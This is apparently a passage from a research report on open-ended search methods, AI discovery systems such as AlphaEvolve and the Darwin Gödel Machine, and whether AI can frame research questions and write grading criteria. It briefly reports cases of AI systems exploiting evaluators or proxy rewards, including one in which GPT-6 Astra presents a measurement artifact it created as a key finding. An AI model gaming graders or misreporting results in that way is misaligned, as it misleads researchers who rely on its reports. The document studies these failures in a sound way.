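In their second, less contrived experiment, a simulated two-legged robot had to walk as far as possible in 15 seconds, a task usually scored by distance traveled. Across 50 runs, the best robots from novelty search averaged 4.04 meters, compared with 2.88 meters for goal-directed search. More than 40% of the goal-directed runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps. Early in the search, a robot can score well by falling forward, but small changes to a robot that does this rarely make it walk. In later maze experiments, *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) also found that novelty search beat goal-directed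 search.

Novelty search still requires the researcher to choose how to measure novelty. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot's behavior by the robot's distance from the goal instead of its position, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Robots in different places can be equally far from the goal, so the search didn't count some useful stepping stones as new.

Woolley (2012) makes the same case with images. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had bred many striking images by repeatedly picking the ones they liked. The same kind of search had trouble finding such images again when they were set as explicit targets. The software had already produced them, so its limitations are unlikely to explain the difficulty.

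### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity methods combine a score with a demand for variety. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. It works as follows:

1. Choose a few features on which solutions can differ, and divide the possibilities into cells.
2. Pick an occupied cell and make an altered copy of the solution in it.
3. Score the copy and work out which cell it belongs to.
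4. Keep the copy if that cell is empty or if the copy beats the current occupant.

Suppose a researcher wants to find prompts that make a model flatter its users. Combining ten topics, such as health and money, with the four kinds of sycophancy described earlier would give 40 cells. Ordinary hill-climbing might return many versions of one question about a quarrel with a friend. MAP-Elites would also keep the best prompt it had found about taxes, even if that prompt worked only half as well as the quarrel question. An altered copy of the tax prompt might later become the best one about health.

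Research agents seem to need this kind of pressure, since the undirected agents in the weak-to-strong study soon converged on a few ideas. However, variety is useful only along features that matter. If the researcher had divided the prompts by length, the 40 prompts would have differed in length but might all have been about the same quarrel.

### What counts as open-ended

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended for a given observer if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. This definition excludes random noise, which, like open-ended search, has no fixed end point.

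The observer watches the system's output and tries to predict what comes later. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The output is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is some T′ after T with:

ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

In other words, something harder to predict is always still to come. The output is learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T:

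ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T)

Learnability means that seeing more of the past always helps the observer predict the future. A television showing random static fails the novelty condition, because once the observer has learned that every pattern is equally likely, nothing later is harder to predict. If someone keeps switching the set to unrelated channels, the output may stay novel, but it isn't learnable, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

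Whether a system's output is new and instructive can depend on the observer. Hughes and colleagues describe a system that keeps designing new aircraft. A mouse could not learn from the designs, an engineering student would find them new and learn from them, and a superintelligent alien might find nothing new in them.

A system can meet this definition while pursuing a fixed objective. Hughes and colleagues describe AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, as open-ended but narrow. Its aim was always to win, but it trained against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did. It kept finding strategies that beat people, and people could learn from its play. It is narrow because the rules of Go confine its discoveries to one game.

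The definition is hard to apply strictly because nobody can watch a system forever, so Hughes and colleagues allow for open-endedness over a limited period. They estimate that AdA, an agent that learned a huge variety of simulated tasks, produced new abilities for about a month of training before leveling off.

### What current systems hold fixed

Several AI systems for discovery borrow from this research, but people still fix important parts of each one:

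| System | What people fix | What the search changes | What it builds on next |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | The problem and the evaluator | A program | High-scoring programs, with some variety |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The language model, the benchmarks and the selection rule | The agent's own code | Agents with high scores or few offspring |
| The AI Scientist | The research area and the stages of work | Ideas, experiments and papers | Earlier ideas, and experiments that a model judges promising |

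**AlphaEvolve**, from Google DeepMind, has the narrowest scope of the three. The user supplies a problem statement, a starting program and an evaluator. Language models propose changes to the program, the evaluator scores the results, and a database keeps good programs for further changes. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the database preserves variety through MAP-Elites or "islands" (partly separate populations). *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which builds on the same design, notes that a person must first write an "unhackable" evaluator.

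AlphaEvolve has improved several mathematical bounds, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) applies it to many more problems. It is less clear how much its evolutionary search contributes. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared a similar open system, ShinkaEvolve, with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, spending $20 on each method per problem. The first method, which sampled many independent programs from a language model and kept the best, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second, which prompted the model with a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, whatever their scores, did so on six.

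The simple methods did not do well on everything. One problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve reached 593 and the simple methods 438, though AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget. ShinkaEvolve, with the same budget as the simple methods, reached only 402.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) gives evidence for the machinery. On one problem of packing circles into a square, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result, and further tests identified MAP-Elites as a key factor. The disagreement may arise because these tests used a smaller language model, which may have depended more on the search procedure. Luck also affects the results. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), code-evolution systems produced the best score in a comparison with agents that imitate the scientific method, but variants built on one of these systems scored from 0.830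 to 0.865.

Reformulating the problem had a larger effect than changing the search. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound in one problem, the uncertainty inequality, from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem so that the search covered more functions and was easier to optimize. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement more than ten times as large. Gideoni and colleagues call the open-endedness of current systems "confined" because people still choose the formulation.

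**The Darwin Gödel Machine** edits its own code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one simple coding agent. In each of 80 rounds, an agent from the archive reads its own benchmark logs, proposes a new feature for itself and writes the code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if its score is lower than its parent's. The chance that an agent becomes the next parent is proportional to:

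weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + working offspring)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. An agent that solves 30% but has no offspring gets a weight of 0.12 × 1, or 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be chosen.

The best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. These Polyglot figures come from a subset of 50 tasks:

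| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The agent that makes the changes never improves | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The last row exaggerates the value of diversity because, without an archive, the system always built on its latest version, even after a change had made it worse. The second row is a fairer test because that version behaves like ordinary hill-climbing. It suggests that building on weaker agents added about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot, though the Polyglot gain is only four tasks. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its score was probably not a fluke. The best SWE-bench agent also descended from two agents that scored below their own parents, and hill-climbing would have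 discarded both.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the system beyond coding and again removed the archive, so that each new version replaced the last one whether or not it was better. Over five runs, the median score for predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper fell from 0.710 to 0. For designing rewards to train a simulated robot, it fell from 0.372 to 0.116. The score of 0 may reflect a formatting error rather than poor predictions. The starting agent also scored 0 because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and the typical run without an archive may never have fixed this.

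Both systems keep a variety of agents but choose among them largely by benchmark score. The 2025 paper acknowledges that a truly open-ended process would also change the tasks as it ran.

**The AI Scientist** has the most open-ended search. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes a system that generates ideas within a chosen area of machine learning, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews it. The system builds an archive of ideas, and in one version it rates each idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. It discards ideas that too closely resemble published work.

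That version starts from a code template written by people and runs up to five experiments in order. The other writes its own code without a template and explores a branching tree of experiments. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the most promising branch to continue.

The researchers submitted three papers from the template-free version to a workshop at ICLR, with the organizers' consent. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which was enough for acceptance, and the researchers withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the researchers judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. People had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, so the result doesn't show how good a typical paper is.

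Lu and colleagues found that newer models and more computing produced papers that their automatic reviewer scored higher. Those comparisons don't show whether the archive of ideas helps. Comparing the two versions can't isolate the effect of the template either, because the versions also search in different ways. In UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research*, Clune, one of the lead researchers, describes a community of such agents building on its own discoveries as a future step.

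### Objections to searching without an objective

A search that rewards only novelty can go almost anywhere. For example, a research agent could produce endless new results by changing a random seed or a font. Lehman and Stanley saw a similar problem when they removed two outer walls from the hard maze, which let robots wander off into empty space. Novelty search then succeeded in only five of 100 runs, and goal-directed search in two.

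They reply that most tasks limit what can happen, much as the maze walls did. The number of features matters less than one might expect, since novelty search still solved the enclosed maze reliably when they described each robot's path with 400 numbers instead of two. Where a task has few natural limits, they suggest rewarding novelty only among attempts that meet a minimum standard. For a research agent, that standard could be that the experiment runs correctly and its result can be replicated.

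Another objection is that interestingness is a proxy too, and agents can exploit it. The definition by Hughes and colleagues leaves the hard judgment to the observer, who decides what is interesting by choosing which prediction errors count. They expect language models to help because these models have absorbed human ideas about what is interesting. This is plausible for sorting through ordinary ideas, but an agent that optimizes hard for a model's ratings will tend to find ideas the model overrates, as it would with any other reward model. Naive or underdeveloped ideas are among The AI Scientist's common failures, even though it rates its own ideas.

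People can make this judgment instead. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes a method in which the computer searches for novel behaviors and a person selects the promising ones. This is harder to game but requires human attention. MAP-Elites doesn't need an interestingness score, but someone still has to choose the features. A program that exploits the evaluator can also take over its cell and perhaps spread to others.

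The broadest objection is that much of science has succeeded by pursuing stated goals. Andrew Wiles, for example, set out to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and did. Lehman and Stanley can reply that his proof relied on elliptic curves and modular forms, which mathematicians had developed mostly for other reasons. Both points are right. By the time Wiles began, others had shown that the theorem would follow from a particular conjecture about these objects, so the goal was a good guide to the remaining work, though it would have been a much worse one in 1700.

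Stories about unplanned discoveries also come from a biased sample, since people remember the open-ended searches that succeeded. The maze experiments avoid this bias by counting failures, but no comparable count exists for science as a whole. Lehman and Stanley themselves warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than pursuing objectives.

### Choosing between them, and combining them

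A fixed objective suits questions where partial progress is visible and leads toward the answer. For example, when speeding up a program, a version that is 5% faster is usually a good starting point for finding one that is 10% faster. Open-ended search suits distant goals with no reliable measure of partial progress, and questions that ask for a range of answers, such as "In what ways does this model flatter its users?" With both approaches, each attempt has to use few resources, since most won't produce anything useful.

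To test whether a score is guiding a search, a researcher can run one short search that selects attempts by score and another that selects them at random, as the control in the maze experiment did. If the two do equally well, the score isn't guiding the search, and running the scored search longer will probably waste computing power. However, a short test can miss deception that appears later.

Researchers can also combine the two approaches. Lehman and Stanley suggest using novelty search to find a rough solution and then an objective to refine it. When Mouret repeated the maze experiment, novelty search alone found solutions fastest, while rewarding both novelty and closeness to the goal produced more exact ones.

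The problem formulation can also change between runs. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led it to valid solutions. The evaluator stayed fixed while the system searched during each run, and people revised the question between runs after looking at the results.

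## Whether AI systems can frame research questions themselves

To take over the work of framing and revising a research question, an AI system would need four abilities:

1. Noticing that a goal is underspecified and asking about it
2. Proposing a question worth answering
3. Writing criteria for a good answer
4. Judging whether those criteria capture what someone meant

Current models write criteria fairly well. The evidence that they can tell whether the criteria are the right ones is much weaker.

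### Asking about an incomplete goal

An agent told to find out whether a model flatters its users can ask the researcher what counts as flattery, or pick a meaning and start work. Suppose it has a 30% chance of picking the wrong meaning and a run costs $500. Guessing then wastes $150 on average, so asking is worthwhile unless the time the researcher spends answering costs more than that. The waste is larger if nobody notices the wrong choice.

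In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues tested whether coding agents ask for clarification when they need it. They shortened issues from SWE-bench Verified so that important details were missing, and had a language model play a user who knew the full issue. Agents that questioned this user did up to 74% better, in relative terms, than agents that had to guess. But the agents were bad at telling incomplete issues from complete ones, and they seldom asked anything unless their instructions encouraged it.

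*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests whether models can choose the right question to ask. Each problem is missing one fact, and the model must pick from a list the question that would supply it. The leading models did well on school math but chose correctly only 40% to 50% of the time on logic and planning problems. They failed on some problems that they could solve when nothing was missing, so being able to solve a problem is not enough to know what to ask about it.

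Both experiments used models that are now old, so current success rates are probably higher. But the tests were easier than research in one respect, because someone always knew the missing fact. A researcher studying flattery, for example, may have no view on whether evasive replies count until they see one. Neither experiment tested whether a model can help a person make up their mind.

### Proposing a question worth answering

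*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) is the best-known comparison of human and AI research ideas. 49 researchers in natural language processing each wrote up an idea, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. A partly overlapping group of researchers then rated the ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing their source. The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), but that difference could easily be chance.

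The human participants probably did not submit their best ideas. Most came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it only in the top 43% of ideas they had ever had. The AI system often repeated itself, and only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas it generated on each topic were distinct.

In 2025, Si, Hashimoto and Yang published a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, in which 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea. They each spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly further from the ratings of the original proposals than scores for the human ideas did, on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many of the measures.

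Reviewers can't tell from a proposal whether the method will work or whether a simple baseline would do just as well. Ideas that sound new may have these flaws more often, partly because some obvious-sounding gaps in the literature exist for good reasons. The follow-up is much better evidence of an idea's value than the original ratings, but it tested a 2024 model in one field.

A more recent trial, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), found a similar pattern. Epoch AI tested six models on tasks that its staff do regularly, including planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. At 65%, Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee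 had submitted it.

The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the tested models could do, without noticing that the measure it had designed no longer measured ability.

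The trial grew out of a smaller one, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which a researcher gave agents three tasks, mostly from his own work, and the agents failed all three. By October, one chart-making task had become so easy for Fable 5.1 that Epoch dropped it from the evaluation and partly automated it. Hong and colleagues saw the best results on clearly defined tasks like coding and data analysis. They also warn that meeting 65% of the criteria doesn't mean models are 65% of the way to automation, since the criteria they meet may be the easy ones.

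### Writing criteria before starting work

An agent with a vague instruction can also fill in the missing requirements itself. AutoSciRub, a system from August 2026, does this before any research begins. *Learning to Evaluate Before Improving* describes the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Break the instruction into small scientific goals.
2. Look up how the relevant literature handles each goal, and check what data the task provides.
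3. Write specific criteria that someone could verify.
4. Use the criteria to guide the experiments and analysis.
5. Check the draft report and its supporting files against each criterion.
6. Revise whatever fails.

For the flattery question, one goal might be to compare the model with people. The literature would suggest endorsement rates, and the data might include human answers to 1,000 advice questions. A criterion could then read: "The report gives the endorsement rate for the model and for people on the same questions, with confidence intervals." (This example is invented.)

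The researchers tested AutoSciRub on two benchmarks. *ResearchClawBench* (2026) has 40 tasks from ten scientific fields. Each is based on a published paper that the agent cannot see, and experts wrote the grading criteria by breaking that paper down. AutoSciRub raised scores by an average of 2.08 points across three language models, and by 2.95 points across three agent systems running the same model. On 20 end-to-end discovery tasks from AstaBench, the second benchmark, the average gain was 16.8 points. The number of tasks that agents completed successfully stayed the same or rose.

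The way AstaBench grades its tasks may explain the larger gain. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026), which covers the harder version, describes a list of 8 to 17 yes-or-no questions for each task, including whether the agent built the baselines, computed the specified metrics and tested for statistical significance. An agent that has written itself a checklist is less likely to forget these steps. The findings of a hidden paper are much harder to anticipate, which would fit the gain of only two or three points. AutoSciRub seems to make research more complete, but there is less reason to think it makes research more insightful.

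Criteria taken from the literature may not fit the user's question. Someone who cares about flattery in personal advice could get a thorough study of whether a model agrees with false claims, because that is what earlier researchers measured. Asking the user a clarifying question would take less work than reading the literature and would settle which one the user meant.

### Training on criteria taken from papers

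Published papers contain a question and one good answer to it, so developers can turn them into training material. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), a model extracts a research goal and a set of grading criteria from each paper. Another model is trained to write plans for these goals, and a frozen copy of it grades the plans. The grader lists a plan's weaknesses, then goes through the criteria one at a time. It also receives a reference solution, but its instructions allow plans to differ from it for good reasons.

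Experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the machine learning goals. That is encouraging, since the grader was no stronger than the model it was training. However, the experts were comparing written plans, and the follow-up by Si and colleagues shows how much ratings can change when someone carries a plan out.

According to a summary of PaperGym in Hugging Face's *Daily Papers*, systems like this often take the question and the criteria from the same part of a paper, so a model can earn reward by paraphrasing. For example, if the goal mentions using a model's internal activity to detect failures, and a criterion requires the plan to use internal activity, the model can meet that criterion by repeating the goal. *PaperGym* (2026) bases some criteria on the question alone and others on the paper's answer as well, and a plan can't meet the second kind just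 by restating the question. It also adds fixed criteria for completeness, specificity and soundness.

Replicating a paper is a harder exercise because the agent has to run the experiments. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) used automatically generated criteria to reward a 27-billion-parameter agent, which became good at replication. Papers often leave out details, so the agent has to form and test hypotheses about what the original researchers did. But the paper supplies the question, so the agent is practicing how to work out an objective that already exists.

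### Designing evaluations for other researchers

In November 2026, the evaluation group METR tested models on a task closer to framing a research question from scratch. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added several judgment-heavy tasks to METR's tests, including one that required models to design AI evaluations METR could use in its own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful.

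The models are improving, though. METR calls Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below" it. The bar is evidently lower than the standard METR would require to adopt a design. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) adds that there were only a few judgment tasks, so it is hard to predict how fast models will improve on them. On tasks with checkable answers, the length of work that models can complete was still doubling about every 3.6 months.

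*AutoSciBench* (2026) reports more favorable results for a system that writes benchmarks for scientific agents, lets agents attempt the tasks, and uses the attempts to remove shortcuts and make the tasks harder. Agents were 22.4 percentage points less accurate on the generated tasks than on human-curated ones in computational biology, and 25.5 points less accurate in materials science. The generated tasks also had higher average quality ratings in all three fields tested.

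The difference in accuracy is weak evidence of quality, since a test can be harder because it is unfair. The ratings are better evidence. They may be compatible with METR's result, because the two projects asked for different things. AutoSciBench starts from an agreed purpose, testing whether agents can do scientific work, and gets feedback each time an agent tries a task. METR's staff were judging whether they would learn something they wanted to know from an evaluation, and a model can write sound test questions that don't meet that standard.

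### One model in every role

If the same model writes the criteria, does the work and grades it, a single blind spot can affect all three steps. Suppose a model that classifies polite evasion as tact is asked to reduce flattery. It would not write a criterion about evasive replies, and it might write a prompt that produces more of them. As the grader, it would not mark them down, so the work would pass every criterion.

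Suppose the writer, the worker and the grader each have a 20% chance of missing a particular flaw. If they miss it independently, all three will miss it in 0.8% of cases (0.2³). If they are copies of one model and always miss the same things, all three will miss it in 20% of cases, or 25 times as often. The rate for real copies would fall between these figures, since the same model can notice a flaw on one attempt and overlook it on the next.

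The process for improving criteria in *SERPO* (2026) could preserve a blind spot. A model first writes criteria from the research question alone, then proposes better ones after seeing a range of responses. It is instructed to keep criteria that separate good responses from bad ones and to leave out those that apply equally to all. This makes sense for training, because a criterion that never changes the ranking provides no training signal. But if every response makes the same mistake, a criterion about that mistake doesn't separate them either, so the model could leave it out.

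Consulting more people can help, provided the agent isn't simulating them. Pereira, Mendez and Baldassarre (2025), in *Towards AI Agents Supported Research Problem Formulation*, propose using agents at each stage of framing a software engineering question. An agent would search the literature and draft the problem, its context and the people it affects. Researchers and practitioners would discuss the draft, rate the revised question's value, feasibility and applicability, and decide whether to go ahead. The agent would also simulate these ratings, for example by playing a technical lead and a product manager. If the agent misunderstood the problem in its draft, its simulated ratings would probably reflect the same misunderstanding. Pereira and colleagues worked through one scenario on paper and say the idea still needs an empirical test.

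It is more reliable to check the criteria against results that don't come from the model. RubricForge, the method in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026), starts with a sensible general rubric and a set of agent runs that already have correct labels. A judge model grades the runs, and a separate step revises the rubric using the runs that the judge got wrong. RubricForge keeps the version that agrees best with the labels on a separate set of runs, and the judge uses that version unchanged on new runs.

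This avoids circularity because the labels can contradict the model, but it limits the method to tasks where someone knows which past runs succeeded. A researcher with a new kind of question would first have to collect examples and label them by hand. Even 20 or 30 labeled examples would probably expose a badly mistaken criterion.

### AI-written criteria against experts' judgment

Experts mostly approve of AI-written criteria. In the co-scientist study, they accepted 84% of the criteria a model had extracted from papers. *ResearchQA* (2025) used survey articles from 75 fields to write questions and criteria for scholarly answers. Thirty-one annotators with doctoral-level training judged that 87% of these criteria deserved at least a sentence in a good answer.

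These figures show that the criteria on the list are reasonable, but not whether any are missing. Missing criteria are the greater danger with a shared blind spot, because a list of ten sensible criteria could get full approval and still omit the most important one.

Comparing an AI's list with one that experts wrote independently is a stronger test. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) did this for financial research. For each question, the researchers scored the same eight responses with AI-written criteria and with an expert's, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. They used a version of Kendall's tau, which in its simplest form is:

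tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Eight responses make 28 pairs. If the two rankings order 24 pairs the same way and four the opposite way, tau is (24 − 4) / 28, or 0.71. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. On two of three benchmarks, FinAutoRubric's criteria tracked the experts' scores better than criteria from five other automatic methods did, but the advantage was mostly larger than the noise on only one of the two.

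As with any proxy, agreement on ordinary responses doesn't make a list of criteria safe to optimize against. For example, if none of the eight responses contains invented figures, leaving out a criterion against invented figures won't change the ranking.

In *Into the Unknown* (2026), agents worked on open scientific problems, following directions that scientists had set. Automatic grading matched all 41 expert judgments of whether a submission had followed its direction. For scientific quality and impact, the automatic criteria covered about 89% of the points experts raised but matched their judgments only 69% of the time. With all judgments pooled, coverage was 75% and agreement was 64%. The samples are small, so these percentages are rough.

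One expert complained that a paper summarized earlier work without explaining how that work motivated the new study. Two of the criteria covered motivation and the use of literature, but a paper could cite the right work at length and still have this flaw. The researchers conclude that criteria can reliably check the conditions a scientist sets, but that experts still have to judge scientific merit.

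METR's tests support the same conclusion. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task where they are given all the arguments and the hard part is judging which are good.

### The dispute over research taste

Researchers often call the ability to choose good questions "taste". They disagree about how much it matters when agents can test many ideas quickly. Suppose an expert's ideas work 10% of the time and an agent's only 2%. If each idea succeeds or fails independently, an expert with time to test five ideas has a 41% chance of at least one success, while an agent that tests 100 has an 87% chance.

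That is the argument for replacing taste with diverse ideas and cheap trials, and two studies support it. In one, the weak-to-strong agents made rapid progress from vague starting directions. In the other, agents worked on ten alignment failures, and giving them human ideas made no clear difference. But the calculation assumes that the ideas are independent. If the agent's 100 ideas are variations on five, its chance of success falls to about 10%, and only one in 20 ideas from the system that Si and colleagues tested was distinct. The agents in the two supporting studies could also use a score to see which ideas had worked. Without a score, a researcher who runs 100 trials has to read 100 reports and has no quick way to choose among them.

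Others expect human judgment to remain necessary. *SciΠvot* (2026) reports that in current projects, human scientists diagnose scientific errors and steer experiments back toward the question. Developers could write a rule for every mistake they have seen, but models follow instructions less reliably as the list grows. *SciΠvot* treats the reliance on scientists as a problem to solve, since a scientist who must keep intervening can supervise only a few projects. Its evidence that judgment is a bottleneck today does not rule out models eventually having it.

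Scientists also have reasons to keep framing research questions themselves even if models can do it well. For *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, the research institute Ai2 interviewed 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. Many welcomed help with large datasets, code and administrative work. Ai2 concluded that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on and how to evaluate them. It wants to work with scientists to build a benchmark that tests agents against the standards of each field.

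Several interviewees worried about tools that retrieve only the studies supporting a favored hypothesis. More capable models might fix this problem, but other concerns would remain. An early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach. Another researcher asked whether a correct result is enough if the person responsible has learned nothing from producing it. The sample is small and came from a network Ai2 had built through earlier surveys, so it can't show how common these views are. The interviewees were divided between excitement about faster progress and fear for the role of human scientists.

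Being able to frame a question does not give a model the authority to do so. A model might become better than any researcher at predicting which questions will prove fruitful, but a particular person would still decide what they meant by "flattery". Models may learn to predict that meaning, but the person has to be able to say that the prediction is wrong.

People who expect AI to eventually automate the whole process point to the pace of change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes a METR study of Anthropic that estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concluded that full automation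 of AI research is closer than he had thought, although a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress.

This evidence is hard to assess from outside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A doubling of speed also doesn't show that AI is choosing the questions. In Epoch AI's earlier *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, researchers described forming hypotheses and planning as vital but a fairly small part of their time. By Amdahl's law, if planning takes 10% of a project and agents make everything else ten times faster, the project takes about a fifth as long, even with people still doing all the planning. Planning would then take up 53% of the time, so research could speed up a great deal before framing questions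 became the main constraint.

A clearer account of taste would help settle whether AI systems can frame research questions themselves. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks AI research into more than 60 tasks and rates how far AI has automated each one, from 0 to 5. It splits the work that requires taste into especially narrow tasks because people disagree about it. For example, deciding whether to scale up a particular training method is a separate task that someone could test.

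Repeating the follow-up by Si and colleagues with current models would probably be the most informative test. The original took more than 4,300 hours of expert work. Agents could now carry out the ideas at a much lower cost, but a good idea might fail because the agent ran the experiment badly, as GPT-6 Astra did in Epoch's trial.
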